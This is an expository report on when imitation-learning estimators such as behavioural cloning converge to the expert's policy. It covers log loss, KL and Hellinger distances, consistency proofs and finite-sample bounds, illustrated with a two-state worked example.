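# Statistical consistency in imitation learning: when a learned policy converges to the expert's

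## Imitation learning as an estimation problem

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to act from recordings of an expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "expert" for one or more proficient agents whose behaviour the learner observes and imitates. The expert can be a person or a program. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses a human driver as the expert for a racing game and a planning algorithm as the expert for Super Mario Bros. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a small language model that learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

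One can treat imitation learning as a statistical estimation problem. The expert chooses actions by an unknown rule, and the learner estimates that rule from recordings of those actions, much as a pollster estimates a vote share from a sample of voters. An estimate is consistent if it converges to the truth as the sample grows.

The question applies to widely used methods. According to *SynIL* (2026), a paper on learning from imperfect demonstrations, developers train recent robotic foundation models (large general-purpose networks that control robots) using almost the same procedure as behavioural cloning, the oldest and simplest imitation method.

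### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. This move is called a transition. An episode is a run of H steps, where H is called the horizon. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, and the action a steering angle. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

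A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In an episode, the environment draws the first state, the policy draws an action for that state, and the environment draws the next state from the transition probabilities. The two alternate in this way until step H. The expert's policy is π_E.

Estimating the expert's policy π_E does not require the expert to be optimal, or even good. If the expert brakes too late, a perfect estimate of π_E brakes too late as well. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explicitly allow an arbitrary expert. Teaching texts, however, often present optimality as an assumption of behavioural cloning, as Santana (2025) does in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*.

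Recovering the expert's policy is also a stricter goal than performing as well as the expert. Suppose two routes to the office take equally long and the expert takes the left one on 70% of mornings. A learner that always goes left arrives just as early but has not recovered the expert's policy. Much of the theory, including the work of Viano and colleagues, evaluates a learner by the reward it collects, and by that measure this learner does as well as the expert.

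A policy also determines where an agent ends up. The state visitation distribution d_π(s) records how often each state occurs when policy π runs in the environment. Ross and colleagues define it by taking the distribution of states at each step and averaging over the steps:

d_π(s) = (1/H) Σ_h P(the state at step h is s, under π)

Other conventions exist. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work with episodes that never end and give later steps less weight, and they call the resulting quantity an occupancy measure. Under either convention, the frequency of a state-action pair splits into two factors when the policy applies the same rule at every step:

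d_π(s,a) = d_π(s) π(a|s)

In words, the share of time an agent spends taking action a in state s equals the share of time it spends in s, times the probability that it chooses a in s. The policy is the second factor, but it also affects the first, because actions influence which states come next. For example, a driver who turns left at a junction sees different streets from one who turns right. How the policy affects the first factor depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner usually does not know. d_E(s) denotes the share of time the expert spends in s.

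### A two-state example

A very small environment will carry the arithmetic in later sections. It has two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2, available in both. The learner can represent the following policies, one for each value of a single number θ:

π_θ(a2|s1) = e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

π_θ(a2|s2) = e^(kθ) / (1 + e^(kθ)), with k = 1/2

Action a1 has the remaining probability. The expression e^x/(1 + e^x) turns any number x into a probability, which is one half when x is zero and gets closer to one as x increases. The expert has θ = 1.

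| θ | Probability of a2 in s1 | Probability of a2 in s2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.378 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 (the expert) | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 |

Because k is one half, the expert prefers a2 in both states, but more strongly in s1. One parameter determines both columns, so a learner that raises the probability of a2 in s1 also raises it in s2, and no value of θ gives 0.731 in both.

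These policies and this expert come from *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), which leaves the transitions arbitrary. Here, at every step, including the first, the environment draws s2 with probability q and s1 with probability 1 − q, regardless of earlier states and actions. Every policy therefore spends a fraction q of its time in s2, so d_π(s2) = q for all θ.

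With q = 1/2, the expert spends 0.366 of its time on the pair (s1, a2), 0.134 on (s1, a1), 0.311 on (s2, a2) and 0.189 on (s2, a1). Reversing the factorisation, we divide 0.366 by the 0.5 spent in s1 and recover 0.731, the expert's probability of choosing a2 in s1. Unlike in most real tasks, a bad action in this environment cannot lead the learner into states that the expert never visited, so if a method fails to find θ = 1, the failure has some other cause.

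### Demonstrations, estimators and losses

A demonstration is one recorded episode of the expert acting, with states and actions but no rewards. The standard assumption, which both Foster and colleagues and Viano and colleagues make, is that the learner has n such episodes, each drawn independently by running π_E in the environment. Steps within an episode, however, depend on one another. For example, a thousand video frames of a car waiting at one red light hold barely more information about the driver than a single frame does. Foster and colleagues point out that, because of this dependence, longer episodes do not in general lead to smaller errors in predicting the expert, even though they contain more data. The sample size is therefore n, the number of episodes.

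Santana, like many introductions, pools all the steps and treats the state-action pairs as independent, while acknowledging that this ignores correlations within an episode. The assumption holds exactly in the two-state example because the environment draws each state independently of what came before.

The policy class is the set of policies the learner can represent. In the example it is the set of all π_θ; in practice it is usually every policy a given neural network can compute as its weights θ vary. An estimator is a rule that takes in a set of demonstrations and returns a policy. One estimator counts how often the expert took each action in each state and uses those proportions as the policy's action probabilities. Another ignores the demonstrations and always returns the policy that chooses by a fair coin toss. The second estimator is useless but still satisfies the definition, so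 estimators need some further standard to meet.

Most imitation learning estimators minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly a policy fits the recordings. Behavioural cloning minimises a loss that compares the policy's actions with the expert's, one step at a time, as in ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. For example, a programmer records camera images and a driver's steering angles, then trains a network to predict the angle from the image.

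The loss most often used with a policy that outputs probabilities is the log loss,

L_n(θ) = −(1/nH) Σ log π_θ(a|s),

where the sum runs over all nH recorded pairs and log is the natural logarithm. If a policy gave probability 0.731 to the action the expert took, that step adds 0.313 to the sum; if it gave 0.269, the step adds 1.313; and if it gave zero, the loss is infinite. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the recorded actions, and statisticians know that procedure as maximum likelihood. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other embodied systems, gives essentially this formula as the definition of behavioural cloning for probabilistic policies, with the history of observations and the task in place of s. When the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, and the policy returns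 one value instead of a distribution, practitioners often minimise the squared error.

L_n is an empirical loss: it depends on which episodes happened to end up in the recordings, and another n episodes would give a slightly different function of θ. Behind it stands the population objective,

L(θ) = E[−log π_θ(a|s)], with (s,a) drawn from d_E(s) π_E(a|s),

which is the average the learner would compute with unlimited demonstrations. The law of large numbers connects the two. Santana illustrates it with a die. Ten rolls in that example average 3.9, the expected value is 3.5, and the average of more and more rolls approaches 3.5. In the same way, for any fixed θ, L_n(θ) approaches L(θ) as n grows, provided the expected loss is finite. The learner only ever has L_n. But any statement about what a method does in the limit begins from L, and for a more elaborate loss the first job is to work out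 what its population objective is.

### Two measures of distance between distributions

Policies assign probabilities, so comparing a learned policy with the expert's means comparing probability distributions. Two measures will come up repeatedly.

The KL divergence from P to Q is the expected log ratio of the two, taken under P:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. If P is the expert's action probabilities in s1 (0.731 and 0.269) and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.111. Swapping them gives 0.120. The divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite whenever Q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen under P.

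The Hellinger distance has neither of these features. Its square, in the form that Foster and colleagues use, is

D_H²(P,Q) = Σ_x (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

For the same pair of distributions this gives 0.057 in either order. The squared distance ranges from 0, for equal distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common (some texts halve the sum, making the maximum 1). The outcome x can be a single action or an entire episode. For episodes, P and Q give the probability of each complete sequence of states and actions under two policies, and the squared distance reaches 2 only when no sequence can occur under both.

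### Offline and online learning

An offline learner has only the recorded demonstrations. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) gives healthcare as a typical setting, since a hospital may hold years of records of doctors' decisions but cannot let a half-trained program try treatments to see what happens.

An online learner can also act in the environment, ask the expert questions, or both. Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, illustrates this with a car on a track. In one arrangement, the car drives laps while the training procedure measures how far they differ from the expert's. GAIL, the algorithm of Ho and Ermon, works this way and uses no further input from the expert after the first recordings. In the other, the car drives a lap, and the expert then goes through the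 images and marks what they would have done at each point. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, works this way. Swamy calls the first arrangement "online" and the second "interactive". This report calls both "online", because the division that matters most for consistency is between learners that have only recordings and learners that can also act in the environment or ask the expert.

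Behavioural cloning is offline and scores the policy on states the expert visited, but the deployed policy has to act in the states it reaches itself. Jarrett and colleagues describe cloning as replacing the learner's state distribution with the demonstrator's in the training objective. The main methods in the later sections aim to restore the learner's own distribution while staying offline.

### Why the limit matters

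Asking what would happen with unlimited demonstrations, though no one has them, helps distinguish two kinds of estimation error that can look identical in a sample of ordinary size.

Suppose a driver brakes at 70% of amber lights, and a learner estimates that share by counting. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.05 after 100 lights and by about 0.005 after 10,000. If a faulty recorder logs the wrong action one time in ten, at random, the recorded share of braking instead tends to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. This error of 0.04 is indistinguishable from sampling noise at 100 lights but about eight times the noise at 10,000, and recording more lights does not reduce it.

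A badly chosen loss can have the same effect as the faulty recorder, even when the recordings are flawless. If the population objective in the two-state example had its lowest point at θ = 0, more demonstrations would bring the learner closer to tossing a fair coin in both states, rather than to matching the expert. Real algorithms can fail in a comparable way. Viano and colleagues prove that some offline learners that fit the long-run value of each action, instead of the expert's policy, can fail to match the expert's performance even with infinite data. Recording more demonstrations, the obvious remedy when an imitator does badly, is expensive and helps only with an error of the first kind.

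## What it means for a learned policy to be consistent

Defining consistency precisely for a policy requires a measure of error and a statement of what it means for that error to vanish as demonstrations accumulate. Write π̂_n for the policy that the learner returns from n demonstrations. In any one state s, the squared Hellinger distance between π_E(·|s) and π̂_n(·|s) measures how far the learner's action probabilities lie from the expert's. The overall error is the average of this distance, with each state weighted by how often the expert visits it:

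Δ_n = E[D_H²(π_E(·|s), π̂_n(·|s))], with s drawn from d_E(s)

In the two-state example with q = 1/2, a learner that returns θ = 0 picks each action with probability 1/2 in both states. Its squared distance from the expert's policy is 0.057 in s1 and 0.015 in s2, so its error is the average, 0.036.

A different sample of n episodes would produce a different policy, so Δ_n is random. The learner is consistent if Δ_n converges to zero in probability, meaning that for every ε > 0, the probability that Δ_n exceeds ε tends to zero as n grows. Some theorems establish the stronger result that Δ_n tends to zero with probability one.

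The convergence must also hold for every expert under consideration. In *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a standard econometrics reference, Newey and McFadden define consistency as convergence to the true value "for all possible true values". Without that clause, an estimator that ignored the recordings and always returned θ = 1 would count as consistent whenever the expert had θ = 1. They call consistency a mild property because it only requires the estimate to be close to the truth when the sample is nearly infinite, but they add that statisticians usually consider an estimator without it inadequate.

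A lookup table meets the definition when there are finitely many states and actions. For each state, the table records the proportion of visits on which the expert took each action, or a default such as equal probabilities if there were no visits. A state that appears in 1% of episodes has a 0.37 probability of being missing from 100 recorded episodes, but only a 0.00004 probability of being missing from 1,000. As visits to a state accumulate, the recorded proportions converge to the expert's probabilities by the law of large numbers. Because there are finitely many states, the average over states converges too.

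The table also shows why the Hellinger distance is convenient. It stays finite, while the KL divergence from the expert to the table is infinite until the expert's rarest action has appeared in the recordings. Foster and colleagues prefer the Hellinger distance for the related reason that their guarantees hold even though the log loss has no upper limit.

### States the expert never visits

A state with d_E(s) = 0 contributes nothing to Δ_n, so a consistent learner may do anything there. No learner could meet a stricter definition that required it to match the expert in such states. Suppose two experts act identically on the road but would act differently on the hard shoulder, where neither ever drives. Their recordings have the same distribution, so no estimator can distinguish them, however many recordings it has.

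A policy class can give action probabilities for a state the expert never visits, but those probabilities depend on the assumptions built into the class. If q = 0 in the two-state example, s2 never occurs, but recordings from s1 still determine θ = 1. The formula for the class, which assumes k = 1/2, then gives 0.622 as the probability of a2 in s2. An expert with k = 2 would produce the same recordings but choose a2 in s2 with probability 0.881.

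The recordings contain no examples of what to do in states the expert never visits, which matters only if the learner reaches those states. A learner that matches the expert exactly in every state the expert visits will never reach them, but one that makes small errors can.

### Parameters, episodes and rewards

Other definitions track something other than the action probabilities.

In classical statistics, consistency usually means that the parameters converge, θ̂_n → θ_E. If the policy varies continuously with θ, the policy then converges too on the states the expert visits. The converse is false for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes θ but not the policy. The weights of a learned network can therefore stay far from the expert's while the policies agree.

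Foster and colleagues instead compare distributions over whole episodes, which is equivalent to the definition above for a fixed horizon H. To see why, we can run the expert and the learner side by side and make their choices match as often as their action probabilities allow. If they choose different actions on 1% of steps, the probability that they differ at least once in 10 steps is at most 10%. So for fixed H, if the error at each step vanishes, the error over the episode does too. Conversely, if the episode distributions converge, so do the frequencies of state-action pairs, and therefore the action probabilities in visited states. Fixing H matters because over 1,000 steps, the same 1% allows the two to differ at least once in almost every episode.

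*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) instead sums the differences between the two policies' actions along the learner's own trajectories. This sum is closer to what a user of the learned policy cares about, but it depends on the expert's actions in states that the recordings may not contain. With a fixed horizon and a bounded distance between action distributions, it goes to zero if and only if Δ_n does. With finite data, the two can differ widely.

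Expected reward is the weakest of the common criteria. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) defines the imitation gap as the expert's expected reward minus the learner's, averaged over the randomness of the recordings. If the episode distributions converge and total reward is bounded, this gap tends to zero. The converse is false, as the example of the commuter who always takes the left-hand route shows. It becomes true if the gap must tend to zero for all bounded reward functions at once, since one such function gives 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn.

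### The two-part argument

To show that a learner which minimises a loss is consistent, one can usually rely on a single argument. Newey and McFadden give one version, and van der Vaart (2012), in *M–and Z-Estimators*, covers the same ground, with maximum likelihood as a special case. The lecture notes by Bloem-Reddy, in *Consistency of M- and Z-estimators*, set out the argument in a form that carries over directly to losses. It has two conditions, stated here for the empirical loss L_n, the population objective L and the expert's parameter θ_E:

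1. The population objective has a well-separated minimum at the expert. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that L(θ) ≥ L(θ_E) + δ for every θ at least ε away from θ_E.
2. The empirical loss converges uniformly. The largest gap between L_n(θ) and L(θ), over all θ in the class, tends to zero in probability.

Suppose there are enough recordings that the largest gap is below δ/2. Then the minimiser θ̂_n of the empirical loss satisfies

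L(θ̂_n) < L_n(θ̂_n) + δ/2 ≤ L_n(θ_E) + δ/2 < L(θ_E) + δ.

The outer steps use the uniform bound, and the middle step holds because θ̂_n minimises L_n. By the first condition, any θ with L(θ) < L(θ_E) + δ is within ε of θ_E, so θ̂_n is too.

In the two-state example with q = 1/2, the population log loss is 0.693 at θ = 0, 0.623 at the expert's θ = 1 and 0.678 at θ = 2, and it keeps rising outside that range. Every θ at least 1 away from the expert's therefore has a loss at least 0.055 above the minimum. If the empirical loss stays within 0.027 of the population loss at every θ, the learner's estimate must be between 0 and 2. A tighter bound on the gap between the two losses gives a narrower interval for the estimate.

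Uniform convergence is needed because the learner chooses θ after seeing the recordings. The law of large numbers makes L_n(θ) approach L(θ) at each fixed θ, but at any given n the empirical loss could still be misleadingly low at some θ, a different one each time, and minimising the loss would select that θ. Newey and McFadden give sufficient conditions for uniform convergence: independent observations, a closed and bounded parameter set, a loss that is continuous in θ, and a single bound on the loss that holds at every θ and has finite expectation. In the example, a closed and bounded parameter set means restricting θ to a range such as −5 to 5. They also show that this restriction is unnecessary when the loss is convex, as the log loss in the example is.

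A 1949 theorem by Abraham Wald establishes the consistency of maximum likelihood under weaker assumptions. Wellner (2001), in *Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, restates it with a one-sided bound. In terms of losses, the empirical loss of a bad policy must not fall far below its population value, but it may be arbitrarily high. This condition suits the log loss, which can be infinite. The learner will not pick a policy with infinite loss, so such a policy does not threaten consistency.

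These theorems assume independent observations, so each episode has to count as one observation, which makes L_n an average of n independent terms. *Extension to Markov Processes of a Result by A. Wald* (Roussas, 1965) extends Wald's proof to the dependent steps of a single long recording.

These results apply when training reaches the global minimum of the loss, or comes within a gap that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Newey and McFadden warn that many iterative procedures may converge only to a local minimum, and suggest starting from several points and keeping the best result. For a large neural network, there is generally no guarantee that training gets even close enough to the global minimum, so a consistency proof for the loss does not automatically apply to the trained network.

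### A minimum in the wrong place

The first condition fails if a policy other than the expert's minimizes the population objective. Adding weight decay to the log loss can cause this. Weight decay is a penalty for large parameters, often used in training neural networks. In the two-state example, a penalty of 0.1θ² that stays fixed as n grows moves the minimum of the population objective from θ = 1 to θ ≈ 0.41, where the probability of a2 in s1 is 0.60 instead of the expert's 0.73. Because the second condition still holds on any bounded range of θ, the learner converges to this wrong policy, even though the class contains the expert and the recordings are perfect. If the penalty shrinks to zero as n grows, the minimum moves back to θ = 1 and the learner is consistent again.

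Swamy and colleagues found this kind of failure in an offline method that adds a fitted state distribution to its loss. Behavioural cloning does not have this problem in their example.

The true policy can also be a minimum without being the only one. A policy is identifiable if no other policy in the class would produce the same distribution of data. Newey and McFadden note that identifiability is necessary for a unique minimum at the truth, but in general not sufficient. For example, a policy might have one parameter for a driver's average steering angle and another for the spread around it. The spread is identifiable because different spreads produce different distributions of recordings. But a squared error that compares only the average angle with the recorded one is the same for every spread, so minimising it cannot recover the spread. For maximum likelihood, identifiability is sufficient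 if the expected log-likelihood is finite. The next section gives the proof for policies.

When several parameter values describe the same distribution, it makes sense to require only that the estimate converge to the set of those values. Redner's *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (1981) extended Wald's results to this case, with applications to mixtures, where swapping the labels of two components changes the parameters but not the distribution. Similarly, networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same policy, so the differences in their parameters don't matter if we measure distance between policies.

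### A class too rich for uniform convergence

The lookup table stops working when states are continuous. Suppose the state is a car's exact distance from a junction when the light turns amber, and the driver brakes with probability 0.7 at every distance. No distance ever repeats, so the table has one entry for each recorded distance, and each entry gives probability 1 to the action the driver took there. The training loss is therefore zero. At a new distance the table has no entry and defaults to braking with probability 0.5, so its squared Hellinger distance from the driver is 0.042, however many distances it has stored.

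The first condition holds because, with distance measured by the average used in Δ_n, the population log loss has a well-separated minimum of 0.611 at the driver's true policy. The second condition fails because the learner builds a new table from each set of recordings. Each such table has an empirical loss of zero but a population loss of 0.693, so the largest gap between the two losses over the class never falls below 0.693. If a table is fixed in advance, its loss on fresh recordings does approach its population loss of 0.693.

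One repair is to pool neighbouring distances into intervals and count within each. If the intervals narrow as n grows, but slowly enough that the number of recordings in each still increases, the estimates converge. Another is to use a class with a fixed number of parameters. A network of fixed size, with bounded weights and inputs, will often satisfy Newey and McFadden's conditions. But those conditions only ensure convergence as n goes to infinity, and a network with far more weights than there are recordings may still be memorising at every sample size that is practical to collect.

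### Training loss, bias and speed

Training loss alone does not show whether a policy is consistent. The memorising table has a low training loss but is not consistent, and when the expert acts at random, even a perfect copy has a positive log loss (0.623 in the two-state example). A loss well below that value on a large set of recordings suggests memorisation.

A falling loss can also be misleading. If the learner with the fixed penalty starts at θ = 1, the expert's own policy, and moves to θ = 0.41, its population objective falls from 0.723 to 0.663 while every step takes it further from the expert. Measuring the same objective on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the problem, because the objective itself favors θ = 0.41 over the expert's policy.

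Consistency is separate from unbiasedness, which means that an estimator's average over all possible samples equals the truth at every sample size. Suppose a driver brakes at 70% of amber lights, and a learner adds one imaginary case of braking and one of not braking to those it observes before calculating the braking rate. Its average estimate is 0.667 after 10 lights, 0.696 after 100 and 0.69996 after 10,000, so it is consistent despite being biased at every sample size. The imaginary cases also keep every estimated probability above zero and the KL divergence finite. A learner that looks only at the first light, and estimates 1 if the driver brakes and 0 otherwise, is unbiased because its average estimate is 0.7. It is not consistent, because more lights never improve its estimate.

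Consistency also doesn't guarantee any particular rate of convergence. Lecture notes from UCSD's *Mathematical Statistics* describe an estimator for the peak of a symmetric distribution that finds the interval of width 2 containing the most observations and returns its midpoint. Its error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times the data, whereas an ordinary average typically needs four times. For policies stored as lookup tables, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the expected reward lost by copying the expert wherever possible. With |S| states, H steps per episode and N demonstrations, the loss is at most about |S|H² log(N)/N, even if the expert's policy is stochastic. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, |S|H² is ten million, so the bound is of little use without a very large number of demonstrations.

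Recovering a policy is different from recovering the reward function behind it, if there is one. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good. Someone who knows exactly how often a commuter turns left still can't tell from that whether the commuter wants to arrive early or likes variety.

### Experts with several equally good actions

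Sometimes a learned policy doesn't need to match the expert's exact probabilities, because any of the expert's good actions will do. In *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) consider an expert that is a program, a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Solving it takes time, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller. In the paper's simplest example, the state is a number x, the action is a number u, and the next state is x² − u². The goal is to make the next state zero, so u = x and u = −x are equally good, and the solver's random starting point determines which one it returns.

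Behavioural cloning with squared error fails here. The average of x and −x is zero, so u = 0 minimises the population objective, but it is not a good action unless x = 0. As the number of samples grows, the distance from the cloned action to the nearest good action tends to |x|. The network could represent either solution, so the failure comes from the loss.

Milios and colleagues call a learned policy consistent if, in every state covered by the sampling distribution, the distance from the learned action to the nearest optimal action tends to zero. They train the network on the cost of its action plus an estimate of the cost that follows, and prove convergence by the same two-part argument, with a set of optimal parameters in place of a single θ_E. Where there are two optimal solutions, the trained network settles on one of them, so it is not consistent by the definition used in the rest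 of this report. If the solver returns x and −x equally often, a consistent learner would have to reproduce that even split. A policy that always returns x has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.59 from the solver's policy.

The looser definition is usually better for a controller, which does not need to imitate a solver's arbitrary choices. But it requires knowing what the expert is optimising, and recordings of a human driver do not include that information. In a simulated task where a robot had to steer around a circular obstacle, the cloned policy spent 861 time steps inside the obstacle over 500 runs, compared with 108 for the network that Milios and colleagues trained with their loss function.

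## Which training losses recover the expert's policy

Behavioural cloning with log loss is consistent if the recorded episodes are independent, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and the class is not too large. The proof starts from an identity for the population objective that also explains why some other popular losses fail.

### The excess loss is a divergence

Written out as sums, the population log loss of a policy π is

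L(π) = Σ_s d_E(s) Σ_a π_E(a|s) (−log π(a|s))

Subtracting the expert's own loss, L(π_E), gives

L(π) − L(π_E) = Σ_s d_E(s) Σ_a π_E(a|s) log(π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)).

The inner sum is the KL divergence from π_E(·|s) to π(·|s). So a policy's excess log loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the expert's, equals this divergence averaged over the states the expert visits. The subtraction only makes sense if L(π_E) is finite. It always is when there are finitely many actions, because it is then at most the log of the number of actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) allow continuous actions in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so they add finiteness as a condition.

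No policy can have a negative excess. Since log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1,

−D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(Q/P) ≤ Σ P (Q/P − 1) ≤ 0,

and equality requires Q = P. A policy that ties with the expert on population log loss therefore has the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits.

In the two-state example, the divergence at θ = 0 is 0.111 in s1 and 0.030 in s2. With q = 1/2, the average is 0.071. Up to rounding, this matches the difference between the loss of 0.693 at θ = 0 and the loss of 0.623 at the expert's θ = 1.

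The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so a policy's error Δ is at most its excess log loss. At θ = 0, for example, the error is 0.036 and the excess loss is 0.071. Any policy with an error of at least ε therefore has a log loss at least ε above the expert's. This satisfies the two-part argument's requirement of a well-separated minimum, with δ = ε, in every environment.

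### Where each assumption enters

When episodes are sampled independently from π_E, the empirical loss of each fixed policy approaches its population loss. If a different process generated the recordings, the same proof applies to that process instead of the expert. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who follows a noise distribution instead of the intended policy some fraction of the time. Cloning this expert's recordings can guarantee closeness only to the mixture of the intended policy and the noise.

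Realizability means the policy class contains π_E. The excess loss is zero only at the expert's action probabilities, so if no policy in the class has them, the policy that minimizes the loss over the class differs from π_E.

Identifiability is less of a problem for policies than for parameters. Two policies that differ in a visited state produce different data, so the log loss can always distinguish them. Recovering θ also requires that different values of θ give different action probabilities in some visited state. If k were 0 in the two-state example and only s2 occurred, every θ would give both actions probability 1/2. The log loss would then be constant in θ, but the learner would still have the right policy in s2.

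Whether the empirical loss converges uniformly depends on the size of the policy class. The memorising table in the previous section is an extreme failure, but ordinary models can fail in the same way. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that amounts to behavioural cloning with two actions, where the log odds of the actions are a weighted sum of features of the state. The class contains the true probabilities, and the labels are noisy. With more features than examples, some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, and scaling up those weights without limit drives the training loss towards zero and the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1.

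Gradient descent does this when left to run. Wu and colleagues prove that the population log loss then grows without limit and that the error in the predicted probabilities does not vanish. If training stops early, at a well-chosen time, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones in every problem of this type. The stopping time in their theorem depends on the true weights, so in practice someone has to tune it, for example on held-out demonstrations. The log loss is therefore the right objective, provided it is not fully minimised over so large a class.

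### The same estimate fits whole episodes

Log loss scores one step at a time, yet minimising it also gives the best fit to complete episodes. Under a policy π, the probability of an episode τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H) is

P_π(τ) = P(s_1) × Π_h π(a_h|s_h) × Π_h P(s_{h+1}|s_h, a_h).

Taking logs turns the products into sums. The first and last factors depend only on the environment, so they add the same constant for every policy. The policy that minimises log loss over the recorded pairs therefore also gives the recorded episodes the highest probability. Foster and colleagues build their analysis on this observation. The learner gets a maximum likelihood estimate of the distribution over episodes without knowing or modelling the transition probabilities. The dependence between steps is not a problem because the factorisation accounts for it.

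For the same reason, the KL divergence between the two episode distributions is H times the average divergence per step. Over ten steps, the example's fair-coin policy has a divergence of 0.71 from the expert.

Log loss also appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner fits a reward function and derives a policy from it. In the version that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study, each reward function has one best policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, weighted by β. The loss is the highest achievable total of reward and bonus under a candidate reward function, minus the reward the expert collected under it. They prove that with unlimited data this loss equals β times the log loss of the corresponding policy, so both have the same minimisers. With finite data and random transitions, the two differ by a term that averages to zero. Unlike cloning,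 the reward-based method needs the environment to find the highest achievable total for each candidate.

### A guarantee for finitely many demonstrations

The convergence argument does not say how many demonstrations are enough. Foster and colleagues give a bound for a finite policy class Π that contains π_E. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n recorded episodes, the policy π̂ that minimises the log loss satisfies

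D_H²(P_π̂, P_E) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where P_π̂ and P_E are the distributions over whole episodes under the learner and the expert. For 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the right-hand side is 2 × 9.90/10,000, or about 0.002 on a scale that runs to 2.

The proof is short.

1. Fix a policy π and let R be the probability of an episode under π divided by its probability under the expert. The transition probabilities cancel, which leaves the product of π(a|s)/π_E(a|s) over the steps. When the expert generates the episode, the mean of √R is Σ_τ √(P_π(τ) P_E(τ)). Expanding the square in the definition of the Hellinger distance shows that this equals 1 − D²/2, where D² is the squared distance between P_π and P_E. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the mean is at most e^(−D²/2).
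2. The n episodes are independent, so the product of their n values of √R has a mean of at most e^(−nD²/2).
3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. Taking c = |Π|/δ, the product stays below (|Π|/δ) e^(−nD²/2), except with probability δ/|Π|.
4. Adding up these failure probabilities over the class gives at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound therefore holds for all the policies at once, including whichever one the learner picks after seeing the data.
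5. Because π_E is in the class, π̂ fits the recordings at least as well as π_E does, and its product is at least 1. So 1 ≤ (|Π|/δ) e^(−nD²/2), and taking logs gives the result.

Using √R instead of log R avoids the unbounded log loss. If a policy assigns zero probability to an action the expert took, log R = −∞ but √R = 0.

This bound implies consistency, because it can be rearranged to show that the squared distance exceeds ε with probability at most |Π| e^(−nε/2). For 1,000 policies and ε = 0.002, this probability is at most 0.045 with 10,000 episodes and about two in a million with 20,000. By the triangle inequality, the per-step error Δ_n is at most four times the squared distance between episode distributions, so it also tends to zero.

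Training does not have to find the exact minimum. If a policy's log loss per episode is ε above the lowest in the class, step 5 changes slightly and the bound grows by ε. The policy with the lowest loss also cannot overfit by much. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation under changed dynamics, shows this by applying Markov's inequality to R itself, whose mean is at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, no policy in the class beats the expert's log loss on the recordings by more than log(2|Π|/δ)/n per episode, which is 0.001 for the numbers above.

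The bound does not depend explicitly on the horizon H, although |Π| can grow with H if the policy can use a different rule at each step. The next section covers how this closeness affects reward.

### Infinite policy classes

A class of neural networks, or one indexed by a real-valued θ, contains infinitely many policies, so log |Π| is infinite. The usual remedy is to replace the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it. A set is an ε-cover if, for every policy π in the class, some policy π′ in the set satisfies log π(a|s) − log π′(a|s) ≤ ε for every state s and action a. Foster and colleagues show that if the class contains the expert's policy and has an (ε/H)-cover of N policies, the squared distance is at most 6 log(2N/δ)/n + 4ε.

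In the two-state example, changing θ by some amount changes each log probability by at most that amount, so a finite grid of θ values can cover the policy class. For θ between −5 and 5, ten-step episodes and ε = 0.0001, 500,000 values are enough. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0105. The guarantee for this continuum of policies is about five times weaker than the one for a thousand policies, partly because this version of the bound has larger constants.

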